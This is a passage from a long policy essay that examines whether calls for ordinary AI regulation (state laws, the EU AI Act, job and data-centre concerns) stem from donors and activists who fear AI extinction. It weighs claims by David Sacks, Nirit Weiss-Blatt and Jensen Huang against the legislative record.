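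The critic in Lawfare also thought the moratorium probably violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution doesn't give to the federal government. That is arguable. Congress can override state rules on interstate commerce, but in 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on states legalizing sports betting because it gave orders to the states instead of regulating private conduct. The moratorium might have had the same defect if it merely ordered states not to enforce their AI laws. Defenders could have answered that it gave companies a federal right to be free of state rules, which the Court allows Congress to do.

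The essay at Schneier on Security argues that voters of both parties want protection from large technology companies and that preemption need not divide them along party lines. Weinberg goes further in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* and defends the differences between state laws. He argues that AI is changing too fast and in too many fields for one regulator, and that states working in parallel will find ideas that Congress would miss. His argument doesn't fully answer Thierer's worry about California, though it works well enough for rules that apply only within a state.

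States can also reduce the differences between their laws on their own. Frazier and Thierer mention a working group of lawmakers from more than 45 states that was trying to write a uniform law on AI discrimination. Both writers disliked the law the group was promoting, but even a bad law would avoid a patchwork if every state adopted it.

Weinberg says he has seen no systematic evidence that state AI laws have slowed innovation much. The best-known ordinary one, Colorado's, never took effect.

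## The claim that doomer money stands behind calls for regulation

In November 2025, while House Republicans were trying to put preemption into the defence bill, David Sacks argued on X that Americans' distrust of AI had been manufactured. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that Sacks blamed the "Doomer Industrial Complex", his name for a network of think tanks and nonprofits funded by a few rich donors. The phrase echoes "military-industrial complex", which President Eisenhower used in 1961 to warn about the arms industry's influence.

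Sacks's theory can connect doomers to ordinary AI rules without anyone having to redefine the word. It runs roughly like this:

1. A few donors who fear extinction fund a large number of groups.
2. Those groups campaign for AI regulation.
3. Public support for AI regulation is therefore largely a product of the donors' money.

The donors are doomers in the narrow sense. The claim can apply to a woman who wants hiring software audited even if she isn't a doomer, as long as she picked up her opinion, perhaps without knowing it, from people the donors paid.

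As evidence, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money". But Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 has the same two percentages, and 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. American media reach both countries, so the donors might have had some effect there too, but it would be odd if they had lowered the Dutch public's opinion of AI more than the American public's.

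### What Weiss-Blatt counted

Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic* and has spent years mapping groups that warn about AI, along with their donors. According to Roytburg, Weiss-Blatt traces much of the money to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who went to prison for fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. Weiss-Blatt calls Moskovitz's organization, Open Philanthropy, "by far" the largest donor.

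Her total has grown. *Test Information Space*, a collection of bookmarks, preserves a post in which she said that two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Including it, she said, brought them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. By the end of 2024, her figure in Techdirt's *2024* was $1.6 billion.

An endnote there gives the sources of about 90% of the $1.6 billion. The $665 million was a single gift of cryptocurrency, which the institute converted into dollars. Another $780 million or so came from Open Philanthropy, under headings for advanced AI, global catastrophic risks, and "capacity building" for work on those risks.

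Two-fifths of the total is a single gift to one organization, and that figure is what the institute received rather than what it spent on persuasion. Some of the Open Philanthropy money may not have gone to AI, since global catastrophic risks also include pandemics and nuclear war. But Weiss-Blatt treats all three headings as different names for funding AI safety groups.

Still, the sums are large enough to matter, and they are growing. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave about $400 million to AI safety work in 2025. Mizell (2026) reported in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* that the organization was planning a $1 billion push on AI.

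How groups were chosen for the map is less clear. It covers the "AI existential risk ecosystem" and has hundreds of entries, including university labs, nonprofits and blogs. Roytburg notes that they share similar language but don't necessarily coordinate. Weiss-Blatt's review of 2024 gives no rule for inclusion and no count of the groups that work on bias, privacy or consumer protection. If groups were included because they talk about existential risk, the map would by design contain few that work on those other issues, and it couldn't show whether doomer money reaches such groups.

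The policies she attacks in that review support the same conclusion. Apart from the EU AI Act, they are aimed at powerful models, and nobody on her list is asking for a chatbot notice or a hiring audit. One group wanted a strict licensing regime and another a 20-year pause. Several wanted to ban models, or the free release of models, above some amount of computing power. Her complaint about these limits is fair, since one of them would have banned Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could already download and which had not caused a catastrophe.

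Weiss-Blatt (2026) also separates the two camps in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, a review of a documentary. She lists Eliezer Yudkowsky and others as "AI doomer figures", and separately lists Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Deborah Raji, who are known for work on bias and other present harms, as voices on AI ethics. Sacks therefore uses her research to make a broader claim than it supports.

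### What money can buy

A few donors do pay for much of the work on extinction risk, and people in the field don't hide it. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, an academic chapter by Campos and Schiff, is about this funding. Siméon Campos is also one of the campaigners Weiss-Blatt criticizes for wanting limits on existing models.

The money probably has its greatest effect on which ideas get staff. Few state legislators employ anyone who specializes in AI, so they are very glad to hear from a group that brings a draft bill, a study and a lawyer to answer questions. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay in Palladium magazine, Landau-Taylor (2025) says that Open Philanthropy directed about $15 million to small AI policy organizations in 2024, and that these organizations play a growing part in writing AI legislation, particularly for the states.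 At $150,000 a person, $15 million would employ a hundred people for a year.

Some of the money has paid people who work in government. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon programme. Fellows whose salaries it funded have since worked for the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee. A Politico report, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, described a "small army" of effective altruists in Washington that dominated how Congress and think tanks approached AI.

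Donors have also tried to reach the public directly. Techdirt reports that Open Philanthropy gave about $7.5 million to Kurzgesagt, a YouTube science channel. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI, which campaigns against the risk of extinction, sponsored a SciShow episode that had 1.8 million views on YouTube. Crozier (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* about groups that publish warnings about AI and have Anthropic-friendly backers.

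Funding can change what gets discussed without buying anyone's opinion. Suppose a foundation hires a hundred people who sincerely fear that AI will escape human control, and nobody hires a hundred people who worry about how software prices insurance. Legislators will hear a lot more about loss of control, even if those hundred people are right.

Money from donors worried about catastrophe should lead to laws about catastrophe. It doesn't explain the many state bills on deepfakes and hiring, which outnumber the bills on frontier models. Connecting the donors to the deepfake and hiring bills would require an alliance between them and those bills' supporters.

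### Alliances of convenience

Landau-Taylor describes several factions opposed to AI. The doomers fear extinction, others worry about misinformation and algorithmic bias, Hollywood unions want to protect their members' work, and moralists dislike "AI slop". He says the doomers disagree about how to treat the other factions. Some denounce them as Luddites, some favour "alliances of convenience", and many are in between.

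An alliance would make sense for someone who mainly wants AI to slow down, because a copyright rule or a limit on data centres might slow it, whatever its supporters intended. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a related case for working with people who have economic grievances, which it says "may be the gateway" to getting extinction on the agenda. It quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First as saying that people talk about present troubles because that is what they feel right now. "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet," he added, referring to the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films.

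If a donor who cared only about extinction funded a campaign against biased hiring software to win allies or slow the industry down, doomer money really would be behind an ordinary rule. Critics of Utah's HB 286 alleged something close to this about its child safety provisions. It would be fair to report who paid for the hiring campaign, but wrong to conclude that the rejected applicants in its advertisements had no complaint of their own.

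Landau-Taylor's essay also conflicts with Sacks's claim. Landau-Taylor despises most of these factions, and says the people worried about bias really want to censor chatbots, but he gives each faction a motive of its own. He says the unions oppose generative AI for the same reason that dockworkers oppose automated ports, which has nothing to do with a Facebook fortune. He also thinks the other factions borrowed from the people who feared extinction, rather than the reverse. Those people had the more prestigious scientists, so the other factions took over the name "AI safety" to share in the prestige. He uses "doomer" only for the people who fear extinction.

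### From grants to opinions

Open Philanthropy denied to Roytburg that it was spreading doom. Its spokesperson said that technology had drastically improved human well-being, that AI also brought "some unprecedented risks", and that the organization supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. This does not fully answer Sacks, because a funder can value technology and still have changed public opinion about it.

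Much of Open Philanthropy's money went to technical research, some of it at AI companies, rather than to campaigns. In 2017 it gave OpenAI a reported $30 million (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, now backs Leading the Future, the political group that opposes a "patchwork" of state AI laws. OpenAI was a nonprofit when it took the grant, and a lot has changed since, but a grant from Open Philanthropy doesn't determine what the recipient's leaders will think about regulation eight years later.

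Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a popular newsletter about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a more direct reply. He said that most people's fears about AI "are not the ones the billionaires talk about", but are about cheating, bias and job loss. If a propaganda campaign about extinction had created the distrust, one would expect people to worry mainly about extinction.

Adelstein belongs to the movement Sacks was attacking, and it takes surveys to find out what people fear. One possible reply to Adelstein is that a frightening video about superintelligence might make someone readier to believe that AI will take her job, even if she forgets the part about everybody dying. That would be a real effect of the donors' money. Sacks's poll can't detect it, but an experiment could test for it by showing the video to some participants and then asking all of them about jobs.

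Adelstein also objected that a risk doesn't become less serious because some wealthy people take it seriously. This is right, but Sacks could accept it and still say that the public holds its opinion for bad reasons.

Some supporters of ordinary regulation think the donors have hurt the cause of ordinary regulation. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) imagines a world where the government hardly regulates drones, and most of the money for drone safety goes to bloggers who fear that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people. Aviation engineers who study drones hitting passenger jets get nothing. Greenwood wants ordinary AI regulation and thinks the donors are funding the wrong people.

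AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for accountability in automated decisions, is more polite. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), says that the group takes long-term risks seriously, but that extreme positions about superintelligence weaken the governance of AI. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe are unlikely to be behind these opinions.

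### How to tell funded opinion from independent opinion

A grant to a group that supports a law doesn't show that the grant caused the support, because funders look for people who already agree with them. Stronger evidence would be that a group changed its position after its first grant, that it dropped a campaign when the money ran out, or that similar groups without the money showed no interest in the same rule.

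Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, another article by Weiss-Blatt, says that Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority area in 2016. Research on biased software was at least twenty years old by then, so the donors did not invent the concern about bias.

The collapse of FTX is weak evidence on whether demand for AI rules depended on donors' money. One of the main donors lost everything in November 2022, yet demand rose sharply in 2023 instead of falling. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed, and that could easily have outweighed any effect of the lost grants.

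Even groups that fear extinction don't always have a sponsor. Weiss-Blatt has also written about Stop AI, a small protest group in California that believes AI will kill everyone. She found that it ran on volunteers, without the donors who support most organizations of its kind.

The Center for Humane Technology is the best candidate for a group that has used money from funders worried about extinction to work on more ordinary concerns. Weiss-Blatt reports that it received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk. Viewers who know its co-founder, Tristan Harris, for criticizing social media and addictive apps may not expect this. But the grant's stated purpose was existential risk, and Harris has also talked about AI causing extinction, so the grant isn't evidence that the institute paid for a rule on bias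 or privacy.

Among civil-rights and consumer groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and EPIC both wanted strong rules in Colorado, and neither is named in Weiss-Blatt's review of 2024. That is weak evidence, because the review names only a couple of dozen of the hundreds of organizations on her map. A better test would be to look up the more than 250 organizations that opposed preemption in November 2025 in the grant lists of Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute and Tallinn's fund, and then check what the recipients had said about AI before their first grant. Coefficient Giving made a couple of hundred AI safety grants in 2025, so this would take perhaps a week. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

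The same questions apply to money on the other side. Leading the Future alone started with more than $100 million in commitments from AI investors and executives.

### "Effective altruist" as an insult

By September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism, the donors' movement, by name. Several leaders of AI companies had just called for slower development. Scribner reports that the Defense Department responded on X with "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under secretaries, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". Sacks again used the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex". In *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) described a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

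Effective altruism started with charity. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill asked people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. An effective altruist can therefore give to malaria charities for years and have no opinion about AI, so the label identifies a person's movement but doesn't show what they expect AI to do.

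In her "bait-and-switch" article, Weiss-Blatt tries to close this gap by arguing that the movement's leaders cared about existential risk from the start and used global poverty to attract recruits. Some of her quotations are damaging, such as Yudkowsky's 2013 statement that the other parts of the movement mattered only for raising visibility and bringing people into "the actual plot". But she also quotes members who felt misled when they discovered the emphasis on AI, so plenty of people evidently joined for other reasons.

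People who use the insult also bring in subjects that have nothing to do with AI. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, obtained a memo by a Trump political adviser that was circulating in the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The mention of shrimp refers to the work some effective altruists do on animal welfare. The adviser also brought up veganism, abortion and rights for digital minds.

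The memo's main target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who insists he isn't a member of the movement. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has said she doesn't identify with the term. Dario Amodei does warn about catastrophe, so "doomer" in the narrow sense might describe him. The journalist Forlini thinks the memo had a broader purpose, which was to discredit public anxiety about AI risk before it turned into legislation. That reading is plausible, but no official has admitted it.

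Critics who agree that effective altruism has close ties to AI companies draw opposite conclusions from them. Pirate Wires (2026) expects employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to have well over $100 billion in shares to give away once their companies are public, and warns that the money will flow into the movement. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, worries that these ties will make the movement too soft on the companies.

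Opponents could call supporters of ordinary rules "effective altruists" more easily than "doomers," because the first label requires only a grant or friendship linking them to the movement. But no example has surfaced of an opponent using it over Colorado's discrimination law, even against Manny Rutinel, the sponsor with ties to the movement. The attacks of September 2026 targeted AI executives and safety donors, not civil-rights groups or unions.

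## The EU AI Act

Nirit Weiss-Blatt attacks several policies in her Techdirt review of 2024, but only one of them, the European Union's AI Act, reaches well beyond powerful models, to hiring software, medical devices, chatbots and deepfakes. She calls the Act a "cautionary tale" and sees the same pattern in it as in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. In her account, doomers frighten people, their fear builds support for strict rules, and the people who listened regret it. If she is right, fear of extinction has produced a great deal of ordinary regulation.

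### What the Act contains

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal regulated AI according to what people use it for. The chapter on general-purpose AI came later.

| Part of the Act | When drafted | Examples | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2021, with additions in 2023 and 2026 | Social scoring; reading people's emotions at work or school | Fundamental rights |
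| High-risk uses | Mostly 2021 | Recruitment software, medical devices | Product safety and fundamental rights |
| Disclosure and marking | 2021, with a wider marking duty added later | Chatbots, deepfakes | Deception |
| General-purpose models | 2022 and 2023 | Large language models | Copyright, and information for companies that build on a model |
| General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | 2023 | The most powerful models | Catastrophe, among other harms |

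Kaminski and Selbst (2026), two American law professors, explain that the core of the Act follows Europe's product safety regime, but the general-purpose rules depart from it. Under that regime, a manufacturer must show that a product meets requirements before selling it. The maker of a hiring program would have to manage its risks, check the training data, keep logs, tell customers about its limits and make sure a person can oversee it.

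Discrimination was the main reason for these duties. In *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting at the Commission, told Spence that the high-risk category covers uses that might unintentionally harm individuals, and mentioned Amazon's hiring scandal. Like Colorado's discrimination law, the Act exempts military work.

The rules for every maker of a general-purpose model have little to do with catastrophe. Makers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Makers of open-source models usually need only the copyright policy and the summary.

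Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, test them against deliberate attack, report serious incidents and protect them from hackers. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A thousand chips, each doing a quadrillion (10^15) calculations a second, would take about 116 days to do 10^25. The Commission can also put a model in this category for other reasons, such as how many businesses use it.

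The Act's introductory text includes some catastrophic dangers among the possible systemic risks, such as help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves. But the same passage lists disinformation and harmful bias, so even the systemic-risk tier covers more than catastrophe.

### How general-purpose models got in

The 2021 proposal had a gap. If a small firm in Lyon built a hiring program on a language model that it rented from an American company, the firm would be responsible for the program's training data and testing, but only the American company would know much about either. The American company might have no obligations if it merely said that nobody should use its model for hiring.

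Governments noticed this before ChatGPT, though their first response was to propose exempting the models. EU countries take six-month turns chairing the Council, where national governments negotiate laws. In November 2021 Slovenia, then the chair, proposed that general-purpose systems should fall outside the Act unless someone combined them with a high-risk use, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). In May 2022, under the French presidency, the Council considered a text that instead added articles on general-purpose AI (Council of the EU, 2022). The stated justification was the "complexity of the value chain", which is also the Lyon firm's problem.

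The Council unanimously adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. Open Future reported that the Council accepted that makers of general-purpose systems should have duties but left the Commission to define them later. ChatGPT's release came too late to explain that decision, and the relevant wording dated from September.

Parliament went further in June 2023, adopting separate rules for "foundation models", roughly the large models on which others build, in its position on the Act. That autumn Spain, which then held the presidency, proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" models, and France and Germany objected, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. France had helped bring these models into the law but now wanted light rules for them. Social Europe attributes much of this to lobbying, including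 an open letter from 150 European companies that said the Act would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reported that the negotiators settled on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023.

### Did the Future of Life Institute do it?

Weiss-Blatt credits Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute with "successfully pushing the EU" to include general-purpose systems in the Act. The institute campaigns against extinction risk, so if this is right, doomers in the narrow sense directly influenced the Act.

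There is some truth to this. Risto Uuk, the institute's head of European policy, wrote in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026) that the institute had pointed out the gap during a public consultation in August 2021. Its staff were also open about their motives. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in early 2022, Brakel and Uuk, who were then the whole EU team, named reducing the "(existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence" as one of two priorities in Europe.

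But Uuk says that other groups gave the same warning in 2021. The people who agree on the institute's importance are its own employee and one of its fiercest critics. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the employee would like to show results and the critic needs someone to blame.

The best evidence against the doomer explanation is that AI ethics researchers also wanted these rules. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru, Alex Hanna, a Mozilla researcher and others published a brief against exempting general-purpose AI, and more than 50 other people signed it. The group came mostly from AI ethics and argued from "demonstrated and wide-ranging harms", not from extinction. They warned that a standard legal disclaimer would let developers escape responsibility. The Future of Life Institute (2023) made nearly the same point that July, objecting to companies that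 escape regulation by declaring their systems unfit for high-risk uses. It appealed to "health, safety, and fundamental rights".

The Future of Life Institute may have chosen those words because they work in Brussels, but they were also good arguments, and people with no interest in extinction were making them too. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, used internal documents in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023) to show that American technology companies were trying to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act. The companies had an obvious commercial reason to do this, so the opposition doesn't seem to have been a reaction against doomers either.

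The compute threshold looks more like the safety movement's work, because it is based on a model's power rather than its use. Weiss-Blatt notes that the Future of Life Institute also wanted strict rules above 10^25 calculations. But she lists this among the proposals of 2024, after the EU had picked the number, so the institute may have borrowed it from the Act.

### What panic explains

Weiss-Blatt's account is stronger on the mood of 2023. In a September 2025 interview with the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung, summarized in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, Mazzini said that ChatGPT had created "enormous time pressure" and fed "apocalyptic scenarios". The institute's open letter in spring 2023 had called for a six-month pause in AI development, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, warned about extinction in a major speech that September. Elections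 were due in 2024, and lawmakers wanted to say they had dealt with AI, so they added a new section to a nearly finished law. Mazzini was well placed to see this, although he had also spent years on the version that others then changed.

Marc Andreessen described the same mood at the time. In an interview two weeks after Parliament's vote, he said a "hysterical freakout" had reached Brussels and complained of demands for laws "under conditions of hysteria", as Shin (2023) reported in Fortune. His description of Brussels in June 2023 is exaggerated but recognizable. It does not explain most of the Act, since the rules on hiring software were already two years old. Silicon Continent, which dislikes the Act intensely, makes the same point about the high-risk categories.

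CEPS (2024), a Brussels think tank, observed that von der Leyen's allusion to extinction "thankfully doesn't appear in the AI Act". Even the Act's strictest rules for models had some defenders with other concerns. Meyer (2025) reported that lawmakers who had negotiated the Act protested when the Commission seemed ready to soften those rules in March 2025. They argued for mandatory testing of models by citing elections, freedom of information and the economy.

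Fear of catastrophe probably made the chapter on general-purpose AI tougher and certainly made it more rushed. But it doesn't explain why the chapter exists, and it has almost nothing to do with the rest of the Act.

### Regret about the ordinary parts

Weiss-Blatt supports the "regret" part of her pattern with complaints from three Europeans and one American, and hardly any of what they say concerns catastrophe. She quotes Mazzini as saying that "the regulatory bar maybe has been set too high" and that some companies might find the law too uncertain to proceed. His remark prompted a French member of the European Parliament to ask the Commission whether it shared his regrets (Androuët (2024), in *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act*).

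 She also cites the Bloomberg columnist Lionel Laurent, who feared that the rules would entrench America's lead in technology.

Mazzini criticised much more than the hurried chapter. He told Spence that the Act was "perhaps too broad", that small firms might not be able to afford it, and that the ban on reading emotions in schools was too rigid. Some policymakers, he said, "focused disproportionately on extreme, hypothetical risks", while others could not tell automation from intelligence. By September 2025 he doubted whether AI needed its own law.

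Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, wrote a report for the EU in 2024 on why its economy was falling behind. The line Weiss-Blatt quotes from it is about regulatory barriers in technology generally. A year later, Draghi asked the EU to suspend the AI Act's high-risk rules until it understood their drawbacks. Those rules cover areas such as health care and hiring, so he was objecting to the part of the Act that doomers influenced least.

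The American in Weiss-Blatt's list is Sam Altman, who said in December 2024 that OpenAI had to comply with regulation before offering its video generator in Europe. She concedes in a note that he probably meant a mixture of EU laws. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't apply until August 2025.

Silicon Continent gives an example of how the high-risk rules might keep products out of Europe. An American entrepreneur whose program adapts lessons to each child said he would stay out of Europe because the program would soon be illegal there. That overstates the law, which allows such a program if its maker meets the high-risk requirements and bans only the feature that infers pupils' emotions. But a small company that can't afford to meet those requirements may see little difference between them and a ban.

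City Journal, a conservative American magazine, gives nearly the opposite account to Weiss-Blatt's. It argues that existing discrimination law is enough to deal with biased hiring software, and that the Act went wrong by regulating uses. It credits the EU for adding the section on general-purpose AI, arguing that scale makes the new models different. In *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, Erixon also finds big problems in the Act's basic legal concepts and disagrees with people who blame everything on the late additions.

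Mike Masnick objects to watermarks in AI-generated text. A language model chooses each word partly by chance, and a company can tilt those choices slightly towards certain words. Someone who knows the tilt can detect it in a long enough text. In August 2026, after Anthropic explained how it was marking Claude's writing to comply with the Act, Masnick argued in Techdirt that the EU had aimed at "a threat that never really materialized", by which he meant deepfakes. He expects people who hate AI to use the marks against writers who only had a chatbot check their work. The EU's code of practice doesn't require marks on text that a model has only tidied up, but Anthropic adds them anyway.

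Masnick makes this accusation of exaggerated fear in the outlet that published Weiss-Blatt's attack on doomers, but he doesn't use the word "doomer." That makes his argument easier to assess. Readers can ask how much harm deepfakes have done and how often the detector will embarrass honest writers, without considering anyone's p(doom).

### Vance in Paris

The most prominent American attack on Europe's approach came on 11 February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator's transcript). He also warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and hoped to see a "deregulatory flavor" at the conference (Boston Global Forum, *Four Pillars Roundup*, 2025). The Associated Press (2025) called the speech a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. The United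 States did not join the more than 60 nations that signed the summit's joint statement.

Vance didn't say "doomer", but his use of "safety" was just as vague. He said he had not come to talk about AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He meant the 2023 British summit, where loss of control over AI was a main subject. But in EU product law, safety also covers ordinary hazards such as a falling lift. A listener could take the hand-wringers to be people who fear extinction, people who inspect medical devices, or both.

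No example has surfaced of a European politician or founder calling the Act a doomer law, though someone may have done so in one of the EU's two dozen official languages. The 150 companies wrote about competitiveness. Brussels Signal's *EU’s vain desire to be AI regulatory boss* (2024) came closer in meaning, criticizing the EU's precautionary principle for making "worst case scenarios" the basis of policy. It compared the Act to the panic over genetically modified food.

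The nearest European equivalent of "doomer" is "catastrophist", which has appeared in an argument about enforcement of the AI Act. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that many officials in the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office have links to effective altruism. "Catastrophist" is his own word, which he uses to distinguish their priorities from those of an AI ethics tradition based on human rights. The worry that these links could shape enforcement is reasonable, since officials with limited time have to decide which of the listed systemic risks to investigate first.

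### The timetable after the omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Act and delay parts of it, in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives most of the current dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
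| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including disclosure; the Commission can enforce the general-purpose duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-made child abuse material and non-consensual intimate deepfakes; marking duties for generators already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose duties for models released before August 2025 |
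| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys |

The omnibus postponed the hiring rules by 16 months but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The official reason was that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for writing the technical standards companies were supposed to follow for high-risk systems. Still, the politicians who wanted a lighter Act got their delay in the part about discrimination and product safety. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* because the requirements are still there.

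Makers of general-purpose models now face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Most of the large makers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have signed a voluntary code that helps them show they comply with the Act, but Meta has refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers the catastrophic risks, and declined the chapters on transparency and copyright.

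## Job losses and data centres

The EU's AI Act regulates software that screens job applicants, but it doesn't stop employers from replacing staff with AI or determine who pays for the power lines to a data centre. Americans argued about both questions in 2025 and 2026. Marc Andreessen had already written of "automation-kills-jobs doomers" in 2023, so others may also have extended the word to concerns like these.

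### Sacks on the "doomer narratives"

In August 2025 David Sacks wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong." *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that these narratives assumed one model would suddenly improve itself into AGI and leave every rival behind. Sacks argued that the leading models performed similarly and kept overtaking one another, that open-source models offered most of the capability at a fraction of the cost, and that models still needed people to give them context, check their output and set their goals.

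That is the narrow sense of the word, or close to it, because many extinction scenarios start with a sudden takeoff. Sacks treated job losses as a separate matter in the same post, writing that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself". This uses the language of doom but does not call the people who make those predictions doomers. Sacks was optimistic, but he did not name any law or say which bill to vote against.

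Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had predicted that AI would wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, was furious at being labelled a "doomer", according to Fortune (2025). But Amodei also warns of catastrophe, so the label could have been a response to either forecast.

### What Jensen Huang said

Jensen Huang, the head of leading AI chip maker Nvidia, said in an interview released in January 2026 that "very well respected people" had done a lot of damage by painting a "doomer narrative". TechSpot linked the remark to Amodei's jobs forecast, which Huang had publicly rejected the previous June.

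The transcript of the interview, No Priors' *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the “AI Bubble” Narrative* (2026), gives only weak support for reading Huang's "doomer" remark as being about job losses. Just before the remark, the host Elad Gil had complained about extreme claims, such as that nobody would work again, that a "God AI" would solve every problem, and that open-source AI should stop. Huang explained what he meant by the word with the phrase "doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative". He didn't mention jobs there, and when he discussed them at length earlier, he disagreed with the pessimists without calling them doomers. The transcript is automatic and loses some words when the speaker changes, but PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'* quotes the whole sentence, which doesn't mention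 jobs either.

Gil came closer to the wide sense of "doomer" than Huang did. When he first brought up jobs, he said that the AI community had always had a "doomsday component" and that this narrative had since spread to parts of the media. He then asked what Huang thought about employment.

Huang did bring up regulation, asking why "PhDs of this and CEOs of that" went to governments with end-of-the-world scenarios and whether they wanted rules that would "suffocate startups". Gil asked if he meant regulatory capture, which Andreessen accused his Bootleggers of. Huang said he couldn't guess what they had in mind, but a moment later called their intentions "clearly deeply conflicted". TechSpot reported that Huang said no company should ask for more AI regulation, but in the transcript he objects to companies that seek regulation "on other companies and other industries". He didn't name a bill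 or discuss labour law.

By July, Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) was quoting Huang as calling both the end of humanity and the loss of half of American jobs "complete nonsense". He wanted policymakers to avoid restricting AI over scenarios that had not materialized. That argument applies to a rule about layoffs as much as to one about runaway AI, though he again named neither. The word "doomerism" in the article is Axios' own. The introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* also mentions his "frustration with doomers and their influence in Washington", but the words are the interviewer's.

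### The case against pessimism

Huang said that when 90% of the messaging is about doom, "we're scaring people from making investments in AI that make it safer". He thinks the first part of safety is that a product works as advertised. Two years earlier, people had wanted to slow the industry down. It spent heavily instead, and models got better at reasoning and at basing their answers on facts, so they made less up. He also expects that as AI gets cheaper to run, millions of AI systems will be available to monitor any one system.

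This is partly right. A chatbot that invents fewer drug doses is safer, and somebody had to pay for that improvement. But the same money also made the models more capable, which is what worries people who fear a catastrophe. Huang also profits from this investment because his company sells the chips it buys. And investors don't seem to have been very frightened. Three weeks before Huang's interview came out, Sacks credited the AI boom with a "2% tailwind" to American economic growth.

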